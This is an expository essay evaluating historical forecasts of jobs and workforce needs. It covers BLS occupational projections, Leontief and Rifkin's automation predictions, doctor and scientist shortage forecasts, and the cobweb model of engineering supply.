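In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer and activist Jeremy Rifkin argued that computers were bringing a nearly workerless economy. He wrote that machines could replace more than 90 million of America's 124 million jobs. That figure is closer to an exposure score than a forecast, since it has no date and isn't an estimate of how many jobs would actually be lost. American unemployment in 2000 was the lowest in thirty years, and employment had risen to about 157 million by 2019.

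He did date some claims about factories. He repeated the management writer Peter Drucker's forecast that manufacturing would employ less than 12% of American workers within a decade. This was right, and the share was about 11% in 2005. He also forecast that less than 2% of the world's workers would be in factories by 2020, but the actual share was around 13%. Many factory jobs had moved from rich countries to poorer ones, where Rifkin had expected machines to do the work.

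### The jobs that did decline

American manufacturing employment fell by about a third between 2000 and 2010, from 17.3 million to 11.5 million. Imports caused part of the decline, so it only partly supports Rifkin's explanation. Still, a study of industrial robots summarised in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Impact of Technology on Labor Markets* found that the jobs robots displaced were concentrated in manufacturing, especially among assemblers, machinists and other workers doing routine manual tasks. Leontief and Duchin did not foresee these losses; in their rapid-adoption scenario, craft workers and factory operatives became a larger share of the workforce.

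Leontief and Duchin were much closer on clerks. Between 1970 and 1978, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the number of keypunch operators in American insurance fell by 22% and the number of file clerks by 20%, while clerical employment in the industry as a whole grew by 8%. The office's staff thought a fall in the total number of clerical jobs was highly likely, but it hadn't happened by 2000, the end of the period they were studying. Leaving out cashiers, the United States had about as many clerical workers in 2000 as in 1990. The number then fell, and by the early 2020s clerical workers and cashiers together made up roughly 12% of American employment, close to the share that Leontief and Duchin had forecast for 2000.

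Computers also seem to have changed the mix of jobs without reducing the total. In a study of local labour markets, whose abstract was reprinted by Job Market Monitor (2019), a large increase in the use of office software (one standard deviation) cut employment in office-support jobs by about one percentage point, but total employment rose. Wages fell for workers without any college education and for some graduates. Conversable Economist similarly concludes that Leontief was wrong about steadily rising unemployment but right to worry about how income would be divided.

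## Official projections of occupations

Leontief and Duchin used a model of technology and demand that projected more jobs than the country had workers to fill. BLS uses much the same input-output arithmetic for its ten-year projections, but it sets the number of workers first and then works out how industries and occupations would share them. It has published occupational projections since 1960 and has compared many of them with what happened.

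### From population to occupations

BLS first projects the labour force. Its economists study trends in the labour force participation rate, the share of adults working or looking for work, within many narrow demographic groups. As BLS explains, they then apply these rates to the Census Bureau's population projections. BLS assumes full employment to work out how many people in the labour force have jobs, and uses a macroeconomic model to project the output of the whole economy.

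The economists next estimate how much consumers, investors, governments and foreigners will buy from each industry. They use input-output tables to convert those purchases into each industry's output, and expected output per hour to convert output into employment.

Industries become occupations through the industry-occupation matrix, a table of how many workers of each occupation each industry employs. In 2019, according to Atalay, 25.8% of the workers at scheduled airlines were flight attendants, 16.1% were pilots or flight engineers and 13.9% were ticket agents. If BLS expects airlines to employ 100,000 more people with the same staffing pattern, it expects 25,800 more flight attendants. The general rule is

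jobs in an occupation = sum over industries of (industry's jobs × occupation's share of that industry's jobs)

Atalay illustrates the method with an economy in which manufacturing and services each employ half the workers. Half of manufacturing workers are in production jobs and no service workers are, so production jobs make up 25% of employment. If manufacturing shrinks to 20% of employment, production jobs fall to 10%. BLS also lets staffing patterns change. If analysts expected robots to cut production workers from 50% to 40% of manufacturing jobs, the projected share of production jobs in total employment would fall to 8%.

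Errors multiply along this chain. If BLS projects total employment 5% too low, manufacturing's share of it 10% too high, and production workers' share of manufacturing employment 10% too high, its projected number of production workers is 0.95 × 1.1 × 1.1 times the actual number, or about 15% too high.

Analysts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjust staffing patterns by hand after studying changes in technology, business practices and products. BLS publishes a list of these adjustments. In one, advertising and promotions managers become a smaller share of the workforce because advertising sales agents need proportionately fewer of them. BLS ends each round of projections with a final review.

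### How the method changed

According to Rosenthal, from the 1940s to the mid-1960s each occupation had its own analyst, who usually extended the past trend in employment or related employment to population growth. For schoolteachers, analysts multiplied the expected number of children by the expected ratio of teachers to pupils. The first published numerical projections, for 1960–70, covered only broad groups of occupations.

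BLS introduced the industry-occupation matrix in its projections to 1975, issued in 1966 and also printed among the studies of the national commission on automation. Analysts took staffing patterns from the 1960 census, extended the changes since the 1950 census, and then adjusted the results. They had to rely on the 1960 figures until they made the projections for 1974–85. For industries, they ran regressions on national output, unemployment, population and other variables, used input-output tables, and studied difficult industries individually. For car manufacturing, they tried the number of people of driving age and the number of families above certain incomes as predictors.

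In 1980 BLS switched from census data to its own survey of employers, which sampled each industry every three years. It also dropped the regressions to concentrate on the input-output model. The number of occupations it projected rose from about 160 to 687. The survey counted jobs, whereas the census had counted people. Some people hold two jobs, so the 1978 total was about 10% higher on the new basis. BLS still gave considerable weight to its analysts' studies when they conflicted with the statistical trends.

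### The projections of 1960 to 1984

BLS has projected total employment fairly accurately, with errors of no more than 5.6% in the five sets of projections covered by Rosenthal's 1999 review. At least once, this was partly luck. BLS had assumed 3% unemployment in 1975, but the actual rate was far higher, which alone would have made projected employment about 6% too high. The projection was only about 3% too high because more people, mostly women, had joined the labour force than BLS expected.

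The errors were much larger for single occupations. The table gives Rosenthal's results for the four sets that BLS published in detail. He changed his size classes, so "small" means under 50,000 workers and "large" means at least 600,000 in the first two rows, while the cutoffs in the other rows are 100,000 and 500,000.

| Projection | Occupations scored | Average level error | Small occupations | Large occupations | Direction right |
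|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–75 | 76 | 20.8% | 32.4% | 11.2% | 84% |
| 1970–80 | 64 | 22.4% | 29.5% | 10.1% | 78% |
| 1980–90 | 132 | 21.1% | 25.6% | 14.5% | 81% |
| 1984–95 | 348 | 24.0% | 29.0% | 12.2% | 72% |

Small occupations are harder to project, partly because surveys measure them badly, so some of the error is in the "actual" figure. Large occupations also tend to be spread over many industries, so errors in different industries can offset each other. The projections are therefore more reliable for a student who wants to be a nurse or a bookkeeper than for one who wants to be a clockmaker.

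The direction column overstates BLS's skill, because its analysts seldom projected a decline. For 1984–95, they expected only 39 of some 500 occupations to shrink. Among the 348 that Rosenthal could score, they got 96 directions wrong: 80 occupations shrank when BLS had expected growth, and 16 grew when it had expected decline. So at most 23 of the 39 expected declines were correct, and BLS foresaw fewer than a quarter of the declines that took place. A forecaster who said that all 348 would grow would have been right for 70% to 77% of them, about as often as BLS was.

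Rosenthal acknowledged that BLS analysts had seemed reluctant to project declines and reported that they had changed their procedures. For 1996–2006, they expected 125 occupations to shrink. The change didn't help much, since in Wyatt's evaluation of that decade the BLS projections were still slightly less accurate than a rule that every occupation would grow.

Some of the wrong projections were less serious than they look. Of the 11 occupations that shrank by 1975 when BLS had expected growth, six were projected to grow by less than 10%, which the *Handbook* would not have presented as a good prospect. Almost half of the 24 such occupations in the 1980–90 set grew between 1983 and 1990 in a more consistent series, so their apparent decline may have come from a change of categories.

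Rosenthal concluded that accuracy had not improved over time, despite better data and better models. His figures for broad groups suggest that BLS's advantage over a simple rule shrank. Applying BLS's projected growth of total employment to every group would have given an average error of about 26% for 1960–75, against about 5% for BLS. For 1980–90 the same rule gives about 13% and BLS 9%. BLS's error was thus roughly 80% smaller than the rule's in the first period and 30% smaller in the second. Much of the early advantage came from farm work, which BLS correctly expected to shrink by more than a third. Without farming the advantage still fell, from about 60% to 20%. The analysts had probably not become worse at their work, but fewer occupations were undergoing changes as large and predictable as the decline of farm work.

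### College teachers, nurses and sales workers

The two worst errors for broad groups in the 1980–90 projections were for sales workers and for machine operators and other manual workers. BLS expected sales jobs to grow by 22%, but they grew by 56%. It expected manual jobs to grow by 18%, but they grew by only 1%. Its projection for professional jobs was also far too low, at 18% compared with actual growth of 37%.

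Much of the error in the projections for professionals came from college teachers. BLS expected their number to fall because the Department of Education expected enrolment to fall as the population aged 18 to 24 shrank. The population forecast was sound, but colleges recruited more older students and young people enrolled at higher rates than before. Projections for vocational teachers failed for similar reasons.

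For nurses, BLS was right to project rapid growth but underestimated how much there would be. This error made up a tenth of its underestimate for the whole professional group. Anyone who trained as a nurse because of the projection made a good decision, which is the test Rosenthal prefers, but the projection would have been less useful to a hospital planning its staff numbers.

The error for sales workers came mainly from cashiers, stock clerks and self-employed sales workers, and the definitions of all three changed during the decade. BLS adjusted for this where it could, and Rosenthal thinks the projections may have been better than they appear. How much better is unknown, because nobody counted the 1990 workforce under the old definitions.

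### Five evaluations since 2002

The table compares the five most recent evaluations. Skill is measured against the constant-share rule and calculated from the share errors that BLS reports. The last two direction figures are for what BLS calls occupational groups, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others.

| Projection | Growth projected | Actual growth | Direction right | Skill, detailed occupations | Skill, 22 broad groups |
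|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–12 | 14.8% | 0.9% | 84% | not reported | 0.40 |
| 2006–16 | 10.4% | 3.6% | 78% | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 2008–18 | 10.1% | 6.7% | 78% | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 77% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 86% | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The growth projections were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the error in its projection for 2012, which was about 14% too high, to the 2007–09 recession. It made its 2008–18 projection while the economy was still losing jobs, and the recovery then took unusually long.

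The BLS projection of total jobs in 2022 was about 2% too low, and nearly all of the error came from the assumed unemployment rate. BLS had expected 5.4% unemployment but reports an actual rate of 3.6%, which adds about 1.9% to employment. It also reports that the labour force was 0.5% larger than projected. Together, these differences add about 2.4% to employment. A straight-line trend would have overestimated the labour force by the same 0.5%.

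The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) attributes the larger error for 2024 to the recovery from the recession and the pandemic. That can't be the whole explanation, because a projection that assumes full employment in 2024 already includes an ordinary recovery. Either the economy could sustain lower unemployment than BLS thought, or there were more workers than it expected. BLS has not published how much each contributed, because it did not evaluate its labour force or macroeconomic projections for the decade to 2024, according to its *Projections Evaluations Homepage*. It did not evaluate the 2010–20 projections at all, because of the pandemic.

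BLS has predicted the mix of detailed occupations slightly better than the constant-share rule in every evaluation that reports the comparison, by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a share error of 15 to 20 points. In the 2014–24 round, its projected share of jobs was closer to the truth than the rule's for 475 occupations (about 58%) and further away for 345.

In both the 2012–22 and 2014–24 evaluations, the rule was more accurate than the BLS projections for occupations that typically need a postsecondary certificate short of a degree, which is of particular interest to colleges. These certificates come from short vocational courses, which public retraining money often pays for.

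The results for broad groups show where the forecasting skill comes from. BLS reports the error in its projected share and how much the actual share changed. When BLS underestimated the change, subtracting the error from the actual change gives the change it had projected.

| Group, 2014–24 | Actual change in share (points) | BLS error | Change BLS had projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | +2.11 | 2.17 | −0.06 |
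| Office and administrative support | −2.07 | 1.44 | −0.63 |
| Sales | −1.69 | 1.55 | −0.14 |
| Business and financial | +1.22 | 1.13 | +0.09 |
| Production | −0.84 | 0.29 | −0.55 |
| Computer and mathematical | +0.62 | 0.45 | +0.17 |
| Healthcare practitioners | +0.55 | 0.04 | +0.51 |

Across all 22 groups, BLS had a share error of 9.6 points, compared with 11.5 for a forecast of no change. Office work, production and healthcare practitioners, which had each been moving in one direction for decades, accounted for 1.7 points of the 1.9-point improvement. On the other 19 groups combined, BLS did hardly better than the no-change forecast.

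BLS's most persistent error has been in its projections for managers. Their share of the workforce rose more than any other group's between 2014 and 2024, while BLS had expected it to fall slightly. The constant-share rule was more accurate than BLS for managers in four of the five evaluations. Leontief and Duchin also wrongly expected managers' share to fall. Some of the rise may come from changes in job titles, since the official count of managers has jumped before when definitions changed.

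### Where the industry projections failed

Employment in an occupation tends to follow employment in its industries, so errors in the industry projections carry over to the occupational ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 finds that the projection of total nonfarm payroll jobs was 6.0% too low, compared with 13.0% for a straight line through the previous ten years. That is a skill of 0.54, but the line was easy to beat because it ran through the housing crash. For construction, the line gave 3.5 million jobs in 2024 and BLS projected 6.9 million, while the actual number was 8.2 million.

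BLS correctly projected the direction of employment change in 69% of the major sectors. It expected transport and warehousing to employ 4.8 million people, but the sector reached 6.7 million, partly because of online shopping and delivery. It expected federal government employment to shrink to 2.3 million, but the actual figure was 3.0 million, and a straight-line extrapolation was far more accurate. BLS projected 924,000 mining jobs, but there were 586,000. Manufacturing employment grew, although BLS had expected a slight fall.

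These errors have different causes. Federal employment depends on Congress and the president, mining on the price of oil and other commodities, and warehousing on how fast shoppers change their habits. A better matrix would not have helped with any of them, which may be why adding so much detail since 1966 has improved accuracy so little.

### The *Handbook* against the previous decade

Assuming that each occupation's share of employment stays fixed sets an easy benchmark to beat. A forecaster could instead assume that occupations will keep growing or shrinking as they did in the last ten years. Maxim Massenkoff tested this assumption in a 2025 study on a much longer record, about eighty years of forecasts from the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, using a language model to turn their wording into quantities.

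Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, summarises research that found that occupations forecast to grow strongly in the BLS *Handbook* did grow significantly more than those forecast to grow slowly or decline. But the forecasts were "not that much better than a naive forecast" based on growth in the previous decade.

The texts contain much careful reasoning. In 1974 BLS expected the trend towards large shopping centres to reduce the number of deliveries truck drivers would make. In 1963 it expected supersonic airliners to slow the hiring of pilots, because fewer aircraft could carry the same traffic. That reasoning about jobs was correct, but the aircraft never came into general use.

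A language model could bias such a test because it was trained on text written long after 1963 and may interpret ambiguous sentences in light of which occupations later declined. This hindsight would make the old forecasts look better than they were, so it can't explain why they were only slightly more accurate than the trend.

Massenkoff concludes that jobs generally disappear over decades rather than years, which is also why the simple rule works. The rule would fail in a decade when a growing occupation suddenly collapsed, and the *Handbook* might fail too. The rule also needs enough years of past data. The Cleveland Fed's state-level version, which failed almost completely, used only five years, covering a slump and the start of a recovery. The number of workers in one occupation in one state is also often small.

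### Whether BLS understates change

The most serious criticism of the projections is that they understate change. Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that BLS often gets the direction right but has historically underestimated the total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. His most striking example is data scientists, whose numbers grew by 553% when BLS had projected 23%. BLS also expected retail sales jobs to hold steady and the long decline in secretarial jobs to level off.

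Other evidence supports him on retail. Deming and colleagues report that retail sales employment fell by 25% in about ten years, which they attribute mainly to online shopping. Data scientists are a weaker case because they had no category of their own until the 2018 revision of the official classification, so the starting figure has to be reconstructed from older categories. Any occupation that hardly existed at the start will also show a very large percentage increase.

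The broad groups suggest that he is right about the overall size. By the same subtraction as in the table above, BLS projected about 3.4 points of movement across the 22 groups between 2014 and 2024, and the actual movement was 11.5 points, more than three times as much.

The evidence doesn't suggest that BLS should have doubled or tripled its projected changes. Atalay compared projected and actual growth in shares of employment across about 100 groups of occupations. The projections accounted for 16.3% of the variation in actual growth for 2000–10 and 25.6% for 2010–19. The lines he fitted to actual against projected growth had slopes of 0.94 for the first period and 1.08 for the second. If BLS had systematically halved every change, a projected rise of 10% would have gone with an actual rise of about 20%, giving a slope of 2, which is far outside the margins of error.

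These figures also show how different the spread of the two sets of growth rates was:

spread of actual growth ÷ spread of projected growth = slope ÷ √(share of variation explained)

which gives 0.94 ÷ √0.163 = 2.3 for the 2000s and 1.08 ÷ √0.256 = 2.1 for the 2010s. Actual growth rates were therefore more than twice as spread out as the projections, which matches Heppner's factor. But on average the changes that BLS did project came true at about full size. The remaining variation came from changes that it hadn't foreseen at all, and stretching the numbers would not have revealed them. Doubling every projected change would have raised the average squared error by about a quarter in both decades.

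Sensible forecasts always vary less than outcomes because they leave out whatever nobody could have known. For a July day ten years ahead, for example, the average July temperature is a reasonable forecast. Criticizing projections as too cautious is therefore fair only where the change could have been foreseen, as it could in some cases. BLS knew that office work had been declining for years, yet the fall in its share after 2014 was more than three times as large as BLS had projected. For computer jobs, the rise was almost four times as large as projected. In these two groups, which are the most directly affected by software, BLS got the direction right but underestimated the size of the change.

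Atalay found a more general sign that BLS was leaving out available information about technology. The BLS projections alone accounted for 25.6% of the variation, and adding the automation-risk scores that Frey and Osborne made early in the 2010s raised this to 33.9%. Among occupations with the same BLS projection, those at the top of the automation-risk scale grew about 16 percentage points more slowly than those at the bottom. Telemarketers may be an example. BLS expected their number to grow by 7% in the 2010s, but it fell by almost half. BLS reports that Frey and Osborne themselves argued that its projections lag behind technology.

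In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defends its usual assumption that productivity and technology will advance as they have in the past. BLS says this assumption has generally held up, partly because employers take time to work out how to use new tools. It makes conservative adjustments for a new technology where there is convincing evidence, but concedes that AI may bring faster progress than in the past.

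The assumption of full employment is a fair defence of errors in the growth totals but not in the occupational mix, since a recession or a boom doesn't explain why BLS expected the share of managers to fall. The assumption of trend productivity is a better defence. More caution about new technology would have prevented BLS's error on the supersonic airliner, but caution made its projection for telemarketers less accurate. Which mistake is more common depends on how quickly new technology arrives and spreads, and both happened slowly over most of the period for which BLS has evaluated its projections.

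Heppner proposes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) explain any departure from an established trend, concentrate on the largest occupations and publish ranges of uncertainty. Massenkoff's results give good support to the proposal on trends. Ranges would also be an improvement, if readers didn't misread them as some did the old high and low scenarios. For now, BLS publishes exact numbers with a warning, and its *Employment Projections* (2026) suggests that readers concentrate on the direction and relative size of the changes. The projections have been more accurate on direction. In BLS's own checks, it correctly identified the occupations or groups that would grow faster than the economy between 52% and 67% of the time.

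## Forecasts of shortage and surplus in single professions

To decide how many doctors to train, a government has to compare how many the country will need with how many it will have. From the 1950s, planners made such comparisons for doctors, engineers, scientists and teachers, a practice known as manpower planning. They often forecast the number of doctors well but misjudged how many the country would need.

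### Subtracting one estimate from another

A planner usually works out the requirement in one of two ways:

required workers = population × required workers per head

required workers = services needed ÷ services per worker

For an industrial profession such as engineering, forecasters estimate the requirement from output instead of population. Supply is the present workforce, minus deaths and retirements, plus graduates and immigrants. The forecast surplus is supply minus requirement, so a negative figure means a shortage.

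The best-known American example came from the Graduate Medical Education National Advisory Committee (GMENAC), which the federal health department set up in 1976. In 1980 it forecast that the country would have 536,000 doctors in 1990 and need about 466,000, a surplus of 70,000. Modest errors in both figures would have changed the surplus a great deal.

| | Supply | Requirement | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
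| GMENAC's forecast for 1990 | 536,000 | 466,000 | 70,000 |
| Supply 5% lower | 509,000 | 466,000 | 43,000 |
| Supply 5% lower, requirement 5% higher | 509,000 | 489,000 | 20,000 |
| Supply 8% lower, requirement 8% higher | 493,000 | 503,000 | −10,000 |

Two errors of 5% would remove more than 70% of the surplus, and two errors of 8% would turn it into a shortage. Level errors this small would have been excellent for BLS projections of single occupations.

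### Doctors, from shortage to surplus and back

American planners at first worried about having too few doctors. In 1959 a committee under Frank Bane told the Surgeon General that the country would need at least 330,000 in 1975 and would have 318,400 at most. In the mid-1960s the health department announced a shortage of 50,000, which Congress and the public accepted almost at once, according to *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy* (Ginzberg, Brann and colleagues, 1981). From 1963 Congress paid for medical schools to expand. By 1975 the country had 378,000 doctors, and in 1976 Congress declared the shortage over.

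Estimates of how many doctors the country would need in 1975 had varied widely. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) *Forecasts of Physician Supply and Requirements* (1980), the BLS estimate rose from 305,000 in 1966 to 390,000 a year later. In 1967 the economist Rashi Fein estimated that the country would need up to 350,000 doctors and have a surplus if demand grew only with population. If people also went to the doctor more often, it would need at least 372,000 and have a shortage.

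GMENAC based its requirement for doctors on medical need. Its panels estimated, for each disease, how many people would have it, how many of them a doctor ought to treat, and how much of a doctor's time that would take. They then lowered these ideal figures to more realistic ones. The results depended heavily on how much work the panels expected from each doctor. OTA found that the workbook for general surgeons offered four figures for weekly office visits, from 43 to 77.2, and that using the lowest instead of the highest would raise the requirement for office work by 80%.

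The health department's own planners instead estimated demand, meaning the care people would use. Based on population change alone, they projected that the country would require 415,000 doctors in 1990. When they also extended the upward trend in visits per person between 1968 and 1976, the figure rose to 600,000, enough to employ every doctor they expected the country to have. However, a trend measured from 1971 would have shown visits to doctors' offices falling.

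The supply forecasts were much more accurate. The department expected 600,000 active doctors in 1990, with the number growing by 15,000 a year. That pace gives 630,000 in 1992, and the Institute of Medicine's *The Nation's Physician Workforce* (1996) counts 627,723 for that year. GMENAC forecast 643,000 for 2000, when the headcount was about 756,000. More than half of the gap arose because GMENAC had counted each doctor in hospital training as 35% of a full one. *The Physician Workforce of the United States* (Green, Dodoo and colleagues, 2004) applies each forecaster's own method and finds GMENAC within 5% of the number of doctors caring for patients in 2000. Supply was easier to forecast because most of the doctors of 1990 were already practising or in medical school in 1980, and few people leave medicine in mid-career.

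If GMENAC had also been right about the requirement, more than one doctor in five would have been surplus in 2000. No survey counts surplus doctors, but their pay and employment suggest that there was no surplus on that scale. Average pay rose faster than prices in the 1980s, when the surplus was expected to begin. It then fell by about 7% after inflation between 1995 and 2003, which fits a mild surplus but also reflects insurers' success in holding down fees. Very few doctors were out of work.

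More doctors did improve access to care. Ginzberg and colleagues cite a RAND study showing that specialists spread to towns of 20,000 to 30,000 people between 1960 and 1977. But a national surplus would not have guaranteed every area a doctor. The number of doctors per head rose by 62% between 1970 and 1992, yet the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that now makes these projections, reports in *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025) that about 92 million people still live in areas officially short of primary care.

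### The surplus forecasts of the 1990s

In the 1990s forecasters used health maintenance organisations (HMOs), insurers that provide care through a limited group of doctors, as a benchmark. The strictest HMOs employed far fewer specialists per member than the country as a whole. Jonathan Weiner assumed in 1994 that much of the population would join such plans, and forecast a surplus of 163,000 doctors in 2000, all of them specialists. HRSA's *The Physician Workforce* (2008) describes two problems with this approach. HMO members also saw specialists outside their plans, and counting that care brought the ratio of specialists to members much closer to the national one. Patients disliked the restrictions, and the strictest plans grew more slowly than analysts had predicted.

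| Forecaster and date | Target year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GMENAC, 1980 | 2000 | Surplus of 145,000 |
| Weiner, 1994 | 2000 | Surplus of 163,000 |
| Council on Graduate Medical Education, 1994 | 2000 | Surplus of 80,000 |
| Bureau of Health Professions, 1995 | 2000 | Surplus of 73,000 |
| Richard Cooper, 1995 | 2000 | Surplus of 31,000 |
| Council on Graduate Medical Education, 1994 | 2020 | Surplus of 120,000 specialists |
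| Cooper and colleagues, 2002 | 2020 | Shortage of up to 200,000 |
| Council on Graduate Medical Education, 2003 | 2020 | Shortage of about 85,000, mostly specialists |

The Council on Graduate Medical Education, which advises Congress, changed its forecast for the same target year by about 200,000 doctors in nine years. HRSA attributes the reversal partly to the HMO assumption and partly to the work of Cooper, a physician who argued that demand for doctors follows economic growth because richer countries buy more medical care. Critics replied that Cooper had shown only a correlation and had treated past numbers of doctors as a measure of demand. But he was right that the forecasts of the 1990s had left out a large influence on demand.

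Shortage forecasts are still unstable. HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected a shortage of 187,130 full-time doctors in 2037. A year later the agency projected a shortage of 141,160 for 2038. The second figure is a quarter lower, although the difference is only 4% of the doctors the agency expects the country to need. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) expects a shortage of between 13,500 and 86,000 in 2036.

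Planning for one profession at a time also leaves out the work that other professions could do in its place. HRSA projected a shortage of 68,020 primary care doctors in 2036, but AAMC points out that HRSA also projected a surplus of 74,770 nurse practitioners, who can provide much of the same care.

### The missing scientists

Planners can at least count future doctors years ahead, because doctors have to pass through medical school and hospital training. Scientists and engineers can change fields, move abroad or take jobs outside science, and even forecasts of their supply went wrong. In the late 1980s Peter House, an analyst at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, noted that the number of college-age Americans was falling. He assumed that a roughly constant share would earn degrees in science and engineering, and added up how far each year's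 graduates would fall below the mid-1980s level. The total came to 675,000 over about two decades, or some 34,000 a year.

House called this a "shortfall", but it contained no estimate of how many scientists employers would want. Readers still took it for a shortage. An editor's note to Richard Atkinson's *Ominous Statistics Foretell Drastic Shortage Of Scientists* reported that NSF predicted demand would exceed supply by almost 400,000 in 2000. Atkinson, president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, thought that might be too low. According to Mervis's *Analysts Debunk Idea Of Scientist Shortage, Citing Defects In Current Economic Models*, the source was a 34-page unpublished paper.

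A National Science Foundation (NSF) study that did not estimate demand for scientists and engineers led to a national warning of a shortage starting in the late 1980s. Instead the Cold War ended, defence research shrank, and many new scientists struggled to find work. A panel of experts called the study "seriously flawed" and said that many fields had a surplus (West, 1994, *Study Predicting Shortage of Engineers Called Flawed*). A House committee investigated whether politics had influenced the prediction (Mervis, 1991, *Congress Presses Probe Into NSF Prediction Of Scientist Shortage*). In April 1992 Congress's auditors testified that several levels of NSF officials had approved the study and followed the agency's usual review procedures (GAO, 1992, *NSF Review*).

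House's error on supply resembles the one BLS made about college teachers. Leaving out demand was a worse mistake, because a shortage should raise pay. Kuehn and Salzman note that during an earlier alarm about engineers, in the 1950s and 1960s, economists found little evidence of a shortage in wages, employment or graduations.

### The verdict across countries

Other governments tried to plan whole workforces. In the 1960s, planners in the OECD's Mediterranean Regional Project started from economic growth targets for countries such as Spain, Greece and Turkey. They converted each industry's target output into workers, the workers into occupations, and the occupations into school and university places. In the last step they assumed that each job needed one particular kind of education, although an employer who can't find an engineer may promote a technician.

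Ahamad and Blaug (1973) collected case studies of such forecasts in *The practice of manpower forecasting*. Hughes summarises the findings of their book and an earlier study by Robinson Hollister, drawing on forecasts for Canada, France, West Germany, the United States and some of the Mediterranean countries. The studies found that forecasters could not be accurate enough to match the qualifications of school leavers and graduates to the needs of the economy, and that the links between education and occupation were much looser than planners had assumed. This looseness helps workers, who can adapt, but weakens the case for fixed requirements. *Manpower Planning in Pakistan* likewise reports that most of that country's forecasting exercises proved inaccurate.

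Forecasts can also underestimate how many workers a profession will need. In 2005, planners in Israel projected the country's need for anaesthetists, but by 2021 the number of anaesthetists had grown by more than they projected. *Pitfalls encountered while projecting the future Israeli anesthesiologist workforce* attributes this to faster population growth than expected, more old people and more births by caesarean section.

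### The cobweb

Students who choose a profession by its current pay may do no better than planners, because they graduate years later. Richard Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, used this delay to explain the American market for engineers from 1948 to 1972.

Suppose 50,000 engineers normally graduate each year, a class 1% smaller than normal raises starting pay by 0.5%, and starting pay 1% above normal attracts 1.6% more students, who graduate four years later. Then suppose one class is 10% smaller than normal.

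| Year | Graduates | Starting pay compared with normal | New students compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | +5.0% | +8.0% |
| 4 | 54,000 | −4.0% | −6.4% |
| 8 | 46,800 | +3.2% | +5.1% |
| 12 | 52,600 | −2.6% | −4.1% |

Each gap is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 times the previous one, with the sign reversed, so the swings slowly die out. If the product of the two responses were above 1, the swings would grow. On a graph of pay against numbers, the path looks like a cobweb, which gives the model its name.

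In year 0, high pay and a small graduating class look like a shortage, but the students enrolling that year will produce a surplus. A forecaster who expects the current market to last will therefore be wrong about both the direction and the size of the imbalance. If the forecaster's warning also persuades extra students equal to 5% of a normal class to enrol, 56,500 engineers will graduate in year 4 instead of 54,000.

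Syverson repeated Freeman's analysis, extended it to 1986 and found that the model closely matched engineering enrolment, with research spending and starting salaries among the main influences. However, the model assumes that students are short-sighted. If enough students understood the cycle and enrolled when pay was low, the cycle would end. The National Academies add that when the United States issued more temporary visas to skilled workers after 1990, employers could bring in engineers within about a year, which makes the cycles faster and the changes in pay smaller.

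### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Forecasts about a profession reach the people who decide how large it will be. The Bane committee's warning of a shortage helped persuade the government to expand medical schools and admit more foreign-trained doctors. In 1975 the country had 19% more doctors than the committee's highest forecast. Judged only against the outcome, the forecast was far too low, but the government had done what the committee wanted.

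Students also respond to forecasts. HRSA reports that more new doctors chose primary care in the mid-to-late 1990s because they had heard there would be too many specialists. In 2020 a widely cited forecast, which used starting data from the disruption of the pandemic, predicted a large surplus of emergency doctors by 2030. *Post-Pandemic Evaluation of Emergency Medicine Workforce Stability* describes how the forecast affected trainees' career choices and hospitals' plans to expand training. Warnings about machines can also affect career choices, perhaps including those of students considering radiology.

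Dutch researchers have partly solved the problem of scoring forecasts that planners act on. Since 2000, Dutch planners have used a model to calculate how many family doctors to train, and the results have determined changes in training places. To test the model, Van Greuningen, Batenburg and Van der Velden (2013), in *The accuracy of general practitioner workforce projections*, entered the number of trainees who actually started and used historical averages for everything else. They then compared the model's projections with the actual number of family doctors between 1998 and 2011. This separates errors in the model from the effects of following its advice, but it doesn't test whether the planners were right about how many doctors the Dutch needed.

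GMENAC's warning was not what prevented the surplus it forecast. The committee recommended cutting medical school enrolment by 10% and restricting foreign graduates. But American schools went on graduating about as many doctors as before, and the number of foreign-trained doctors in hospital training rose from 12,433 in 1988 to 22,706 in 1993. Supply came out close to the forecast, so the error must have been in the estimate of how many doctors would be needed.

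The shortage forecasts of the 2000s coincided with a large increase in medical students and doctors. In 2008 HRSA assumed that medical schools would keep producing about 16,000 graduates a year and expected 952,000 doctors in 2020. The number of medical students has since risen from about 66,000 to 99,562. By 2023 there were about 1.15 million doctors, including those in training. That is well above HRSA's forecast, even allowing for doctors over 75, whom the forecast left out, and above the roughly one million that its projected growth in demand implied for 2020. HRSA still projects a shortage because its estimate of demand has also risen.

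### The planners' defence

Planners reply that somebody has to decide how many people to train. A doctor needs a decade or more of training after school, governments pay for much of it, and a legislature that refuses to forecast will repeat last year's number. HRSA argues that policymakers need at least ten years' notice of changes in supply and demand. The cobweb cycle strengthens this argument, since current pay is a poor guide to the market a new student will enter.

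Defenders of these forecasts can also say that critics mistake conditional projections for predictions. OTA recommended that planners state their assumptions and publish several forecasts based on different ones. That would have helped in 1980, when the choice of starting year for one trend changed the forecast by up to 185,000 doctors. But a legislature funding medical schools still has to choose one forecast, and planners had no reliable way to tell it which.

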